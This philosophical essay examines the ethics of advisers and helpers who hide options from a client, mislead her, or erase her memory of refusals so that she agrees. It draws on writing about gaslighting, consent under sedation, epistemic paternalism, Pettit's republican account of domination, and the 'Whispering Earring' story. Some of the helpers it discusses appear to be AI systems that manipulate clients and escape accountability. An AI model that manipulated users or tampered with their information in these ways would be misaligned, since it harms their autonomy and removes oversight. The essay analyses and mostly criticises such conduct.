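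The four acts also leave the client with different defences. If the adviser lies, she can compare his claim with her own statements and hold it against him later. If he misleads her, he may be able to defend his exact words, but she still has the evidence that would correct her mistake. If he says nothing, she can ask, or treat his silence as a bad sign. If he erases her memory of the loss, she has no reason to ask and nothing to compare with what he says next.

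### What tampering with memory adds

To object to how someone treated her, a client has to notice it, remember it and trust her memory enough to speak up. Most wrongs don't affect these abilities. A man who buys a bad roof can complain, warn his neighbours and refuse to deal with the salesman again. If the salesman also erases the buyer's memory of the sale, he removes evidence of what he did.

A provider can get a similar result without changing the memory. The term "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*. In the 1944 film version, a husband hides his wife's belongings, tells her she has lost them, and lets her think she is imagining the gaslights dimming. She remembers what happened well enough, but comes to believe she is losing her mind.

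Kate Abramson, who wrote an influential 2014 article and a 2024 book on gaslighting, distinguishes it from merely telling someone that she is wrong. The gaslighter tries to make his target see her own perceptions, memories and reactions as so groundless that they seem crazy. Abramson argues that he can't tolerate the possibility of disagreement, so he tries to undermine the independent point of view that would let her disagree with him.

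Erasing a client's memory of a refusal isn't gaslighting in Abramson's sense, because the provider may want only the sale and needn't care what the client thinks of her own mind. She may remain fully confident in her memory, whereas a gaslighted client has lost confidence in a memory she still has. Both practices prevent the client from holding the provider to account, and a provider can combine them. If some trace of an earlier refusal survives, such as a note or a feeling of having heard the offer before, the provider can get her to disregard it by persuading her that she is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gaslighting may make its target more vulnerable to further manipulation.

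In *The Normativity of Memory Modification* (2008), Matthew Liao and Anders Sandberg discuss five ethical concerns about changing memories: truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and obligations to others. All five apply to a client whose adviser cheats her and then erases her memory of it. She has a false picture of her past. She can't resent the adviser, though she has good reason to. She doesn't know that she once realized he was cheating her. She can't use the experience the next time he calls, and she can't warn his other clients.

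Liao and Sandberg conclude that people may decide for themselves whether to modify their memories, as long as they don't harm themselves or others in certain ways and have no duty to keep the memory. A witness to a crime might have such a duty. This permission belongs to the person whose memories would be changed, so a provider who wants to rely on it needs the client's consent.

### Consent before an erasure

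Many patients agree to lose their memory of a medical procedure. Doctors often use midazolam, a sedative that can leave a patient awake but forgetful, for minor operations and uncomfortable examinations. The drug mainly affects new memories, so patients can usually still remember agreeing to it.

Consent works fairly well for sedation that causes amnesia. The patient agrees beforehand, with her memory intact, to forget a short, definite period, and she knows roughly what will happen during it. The forgetting is meant to spare her distress, and nobody uses it to get her agreement to something else. Other staff are present, and the clinic keeps notes that she can ask to see. Her consent doesn't allow the doctors to conceal anything that goes wrong while she is sedated.

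Her consent also covers only what she agreed to. Suppose the surgeon finds a second, non-urgent problem and asks her under sedation whether he may treat it too. She might say yes, but doctors do not normally rely on a sedated patient's answer. If they did, a surgeon could keep asking until she agreed, like the salesman on the telephone.

Even this kind of forgetting affects later choices. Suppose 100 patients need a second treatment that they could reasonably decline, and the first hurt 30 of them so much that they would decline the second if they remembered. If sedation makes them forget, all 100 may come back. They all consented to the first treatment and to forgetting it, but 30 now consent to the second without knowing a fact that would have changed their minds. The clinic can fix this by telling patients how they reacted. They may forget that conversation too if it happens soon after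 they receive the drug, so the clinic should also put the information in writing or tell someone who came with them.

### Consent renewed after an erasure

A client's repeated agreement adds little to a provider's defence if she learns nothing between one answer and the next. Suppose she lets an assistant erase her memory of each working week, perhaps because the work is upsetting, and it asks her every Monday whether she wants to continue. After a year she has said yes 50 times, but these answers are little better than one because she gave them all based on the same information, without knowing what the work had been like.

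It matters more whether a refusal would have been preserved, because her record would look the same if the assistant had erased some refusals and asked again. Renewed consent therefore has value only if a withdrawal would take effect and someone else would know about it.

It also matters whether a client answers before or after an erasure. Suppose she objects beforehand, the provider carries it out anyway, and she later tells him sincerely that she doesn't mind. By then she has lost what she objected to losing. If the less informed self should defer to the better informed one, as Bradley proposed for beliefs, her earlier objection should count for more. She also can't forgive the provider for what he took, because she doesn't know what it was.

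The opposite conflict arises if she chose to forget and later wants to know again, like the old man in the tale. Respecting only his latest wish makes him repeat the cycle of learning and forgetting, but respecting only the earlier one binds him to a decision he can't examine. He could have avoided this by asking the hag, when he made his second wish, to tell him later that he had once known the answer and had chosen to lose it. He could then decide whether to trust his earlier judgement without first reliving what led to it.

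### Consent formed on information that the provider selected

Consent can go wrong even when nobody erases any information. In medical ethics, many proposed conditions for informed consent require that no one manipulated the patient into giving it. This requirement is hard to apply when the person asking for consent also explains the choice, as when a surgeon decides whether to quote the survival rate or the death rate.

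In The Guardian, Sunstein proposes that a legal right against manipulation should focus on the worst cases, in which people don't clearly understand that they are committing themselves to terms and wouldn't agree to those terms with full knowledge. For example, he would forbid companies from billing people under terms they didn't actively accept, unless those people would clearly have agreed if asked.

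The fund adviser meets this standard because his client knows the terms on which he advises her. She has agreed to act on uncertain advice, and she knows how uncertain it is. She doesn't know what the fund will do on a given day. If she did, she would refuse his advice on every bad day, but the same is true of almost any honest gamble that she loses.

However, if the adviser himself describes his rule for controlling her information, he also controls what she knows when she consents to it. An independent auditor can solve this problem, and so can making the rule public, as a school does with its grading policy. Without such a safeguard, her agreement to the rule needs as much scrutiny as her agreement to buy.

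A helper that hides options from a client may claim that she would agree to this if she knew everything it knows. The claim is hard for her to check, but the helper can test it by showing a sample of clients the complete list and asking how they feel about the omissions. If most are annoyed, the helper was wrong about what clients would accept. If most are grateful, it has some evidence for its claim, but it still doesn't have the consent of the clients it didn't ask.

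### Control for the client's own good

Sunstein writes that doctors found his father had an untreatable brain tumour and about a year to live. His mother told his father that the tests had found nothing serious, and told her son to keep the secret. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie. The lie may have given his father some peace, but it also kept him from deciding for himself how to spend his last year.

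In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman described a different kind of benevolent control, which he called *epistemic paternalism*. It aims to give people more accurate beliefs, not to make them happier. His examples include the rules of evidence in American courts, which let a judge keep relevant evidence from a jury if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

Withholding information can help a person who would overreact to it. Suppose that the other evidence in a trial leaves a juror at even odds, and that news of the defendant's earlier conviction should multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5, for a probability of 0.6. If the juror overreacts and multiplies the odds by ten, her probability rises to 0.91. If she never hears about the conviction, it stays at 0.5, which is much closer to 0.6. The theorem that free information cannot hurt doesn't apply to her, because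 it assumes that people update correctly.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij extended this defence in a 2013 book. He argues that we often can't rely on people to correct their own biases, because they tend to think they are less biased than others and so see no need for help. He therefore allows others to interfere with how people inquire, without consulting them, on two conditions. The evidence must make it very likely that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs, and the aim of improving their beliefs must not conflict with other moral or practical reasons.

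A helper that removes versions that don't work from a list of software does well by this standard, because the client would gain nothing from seeing them. The standard doesn't support the provider who erases refusals, since he wants a yes rather than more accurate beliefs. It also excludes the disguised computer, which improves the helper's beliefs about the client but makes the client's own beliefs worse.

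Epistemic paternalism could sometimes favour erasure, though. Suppose a vivid news report has made a client greatly overestimate the danger of flying. If her provider erased the report from her memory, her estimate would become more accurate. Goldman's courtroom examples don't involve erasing memories. They concern evidence that jurors never hear, and when a witness blurts out something improper, the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. If a harmless pill could make them forget the remark, accuracy alone would favour using it, but the jurors could fairly expect someone to ask them first.

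### Replies from autonomy

*Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) sets out two arguments against benevolent control, one based on people's interests and the other on their autonomy. The first is that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion replace people's choices about their own lives with those of outsiders, who usually know less about them. The second is that, on Kantian grounds, all three are wrong because they take away people's agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy.

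The argument from interests is weak against a helper that knows more than the client, for example about which software versions will run, but strong against one that has to guess which house the client would like. This matches the results of Emmons and colleagues, in which helpers had a reason to hide more products when they had more private information.

The Kantian argument doesn't depend on who knows more, but it needs an account of how a benevolent provider fails to respect the client. Massimo Renzo offers one, arguing that a manipulator uses his target's capacity to reason for his own ends rather than disabling it. This is true even when the manipulator only wants to help her reach her own goal, because he still doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

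Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much here. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily reject all manipulation. Romantic love, for example, often involves a lot of it. Her point applies to the man with the roof, who says yes himself. Her critics can reply that people who act on false information are less able to achieve the ends they chose, which reduces their autonomy in one sense. A man whose refusals disappear is even worse off, because he also can't make his decisions last.

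Manipulation can support a person's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has firmly decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would think the friend was justified but still wish he had found another way. On this view, manipulation is wrong to some degree even when other considerations outweigh the wrong. Others hold that manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all.

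This difference affects what the helper with the list should do. If secret editing is always somewhat wrong, the helper should switch to any open method that works equally well, such as printing the unsuitable versions in grey. If it is harmless in this case, the helper has no moral reason to switch.

### Power that nobody misuses

Another objection to benevolent control applies even to a provider who never interferes. Philip Pettit, who revived the republican idea of freedom in a 1997 book, holds that people are unfree to the extent that someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will. He calls this *domination*, and counts manipulation as a form of interference. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only if he lets her, and she has good reason to keep him in a good mood.

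A client whose provider could erase her memories is in a similar position, even if he never does so. Once she knows about the power, she may avoid criticising him in case he removes the criticism. On Pettit's view, she is less free than a client whose adviser tells her nothing but can't alter her memories.

Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether someone merely has the power to interfere. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never give an order is nearly as free to act as anyone else, however bad her position is in other ways. This gives the client limited comfort, because she can judge the probability only from the provider's past conduct, and she would remember nothing wrong whether the provider had erased her memories skilfully or had never erased any.

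Pettit doesn't object to interference on terms that the affected person set and can change. In his example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses to return it sooner, he interferes on the man's terms. Sedation under the usual safeguards comes close to this. So does a helper with a button that shows the hidden entries, because the client can undo the helper's choices whenever she likes.

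Terms like these fail if the friend can make the owner forget that he owned a key. People usually deal with domination by making the powerful answerable, through complaints, appeals and the right to leave. These work only if someone remembers what happened. If someone can tamper with the client's own memory, other people have to hold the records and be able to act on them for her.

The fund adviser who must follow a known rule can't change his messages at will, so he dominates his client less than an adviser who might say anything. But he chose the rule, and if he is the only adviser available, she must accept his terms or go without advice. Pettit would then have reason to object, even though nothing about the rule is secret.

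### The earring that is always right

Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (first published in the 2012 blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*) describes a provider to which almost none of the usual complaints apply. The earring's advice always serves its wearer's happiness and is always better than what she would have thought of herself. The first thing it whispers is that she would be better off taking it off. If she ignores this, it never suggests it again.

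At first the earring advises its wearer only on major decisions. Later it tells her when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast. Finally it speaks in hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, and she follows them by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. A chronicle of 274 wearers records none who regretted taking the advice. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial have noticed that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thought, has wasted away, while the parts that control reflexes have grown. A visiting sage learns this, puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it away.

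Most readers take the story as a warning against letting anything else make one's decisions, however well it chooses. The wearer gets a good life but is no longer the one living it. When one early reader said it wouldn't matter who was living such a life, Scott Alexander asked whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and then lived a similar but better life.

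According to a 2026 defence of the earring, it has no goals of its own and warns every wearer before it starts, which no clever predator would do. On this account, if someone can lead a coherent human life without a working neocortex, her memories, habits and values must be stored somewhere. The earring is the only candidate, so her mind may have moved there. The defence draws on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whatever carries it. It also compares the earring to stimulants for attention disorders, which help people do what they already wanted to do.

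On this reading, the earring's first whisper, that the wearer would be better off removing it, is a form of informed consent. The advice is true for the many people who believe that losing their neocortex would be death even if their life appeared to go on. The defender admits that the warning would fall short of modern medical standards, and that wearers may have recorded no regret only because they could no longer express any.

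In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that the earring doesn't continue the wearer's own thinking, because it makes better decisions than she would. A chess champion who copied a computer's moves would win more games but do less of the playing. Another reader felt tempted to use the earring for real-world tasks but not at all for a favourite video game.

Both sides could use another detail in the chronicle, which records nobody who disobeyed the earring without regretting it. The earring's first piece of advice was a warning to take it off, so everyone who kept it on had disobeyed it. Taken literally, the chronicle implies that they all regretted keeping it on. Otherwise, the record must exclude that first warning.

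The warning has a serious weakness as a test of consent because the earring gives it only once. The wearer hears it when she knows least about what she is giving up, and the earring doesn't repeat it before moving from advice about careers to advice about breakfast, and then to instructions for moving her muscles. By the last stage she may no longer be able to consider it. Similarly, a surgeon who got consent for a small operation and then kept extending it could not defend himself by saying he had advised the patient against the first cut.

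Accounts of manipulation differ more sharply about the earring than about any human provider. The earring speaks directly to its wearer, so its influence isn't hidden in the ordinary sense. It doesn't lead her into mistakes, except perhaps keeping it on, which it advised against. But it tells her what to do without telling her why, so on Klenk's account it is manipulative if it doesn't care whether she sees her reasons. On Sunstein's account, the problem grows as she deliberates less and eventually stops.

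Pettit's objection applies however good the advice is. A new wearer can take the earring off whenever she wants, as the sage did after two hours, but someone who moves by its clicks can probably take it off only if it directs her to. One of the story's first readers proposed wearing it for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month whenever it recommended something for which the reader could see no rationale. That would make the advice less useful, but the wearer would still be able to stop.
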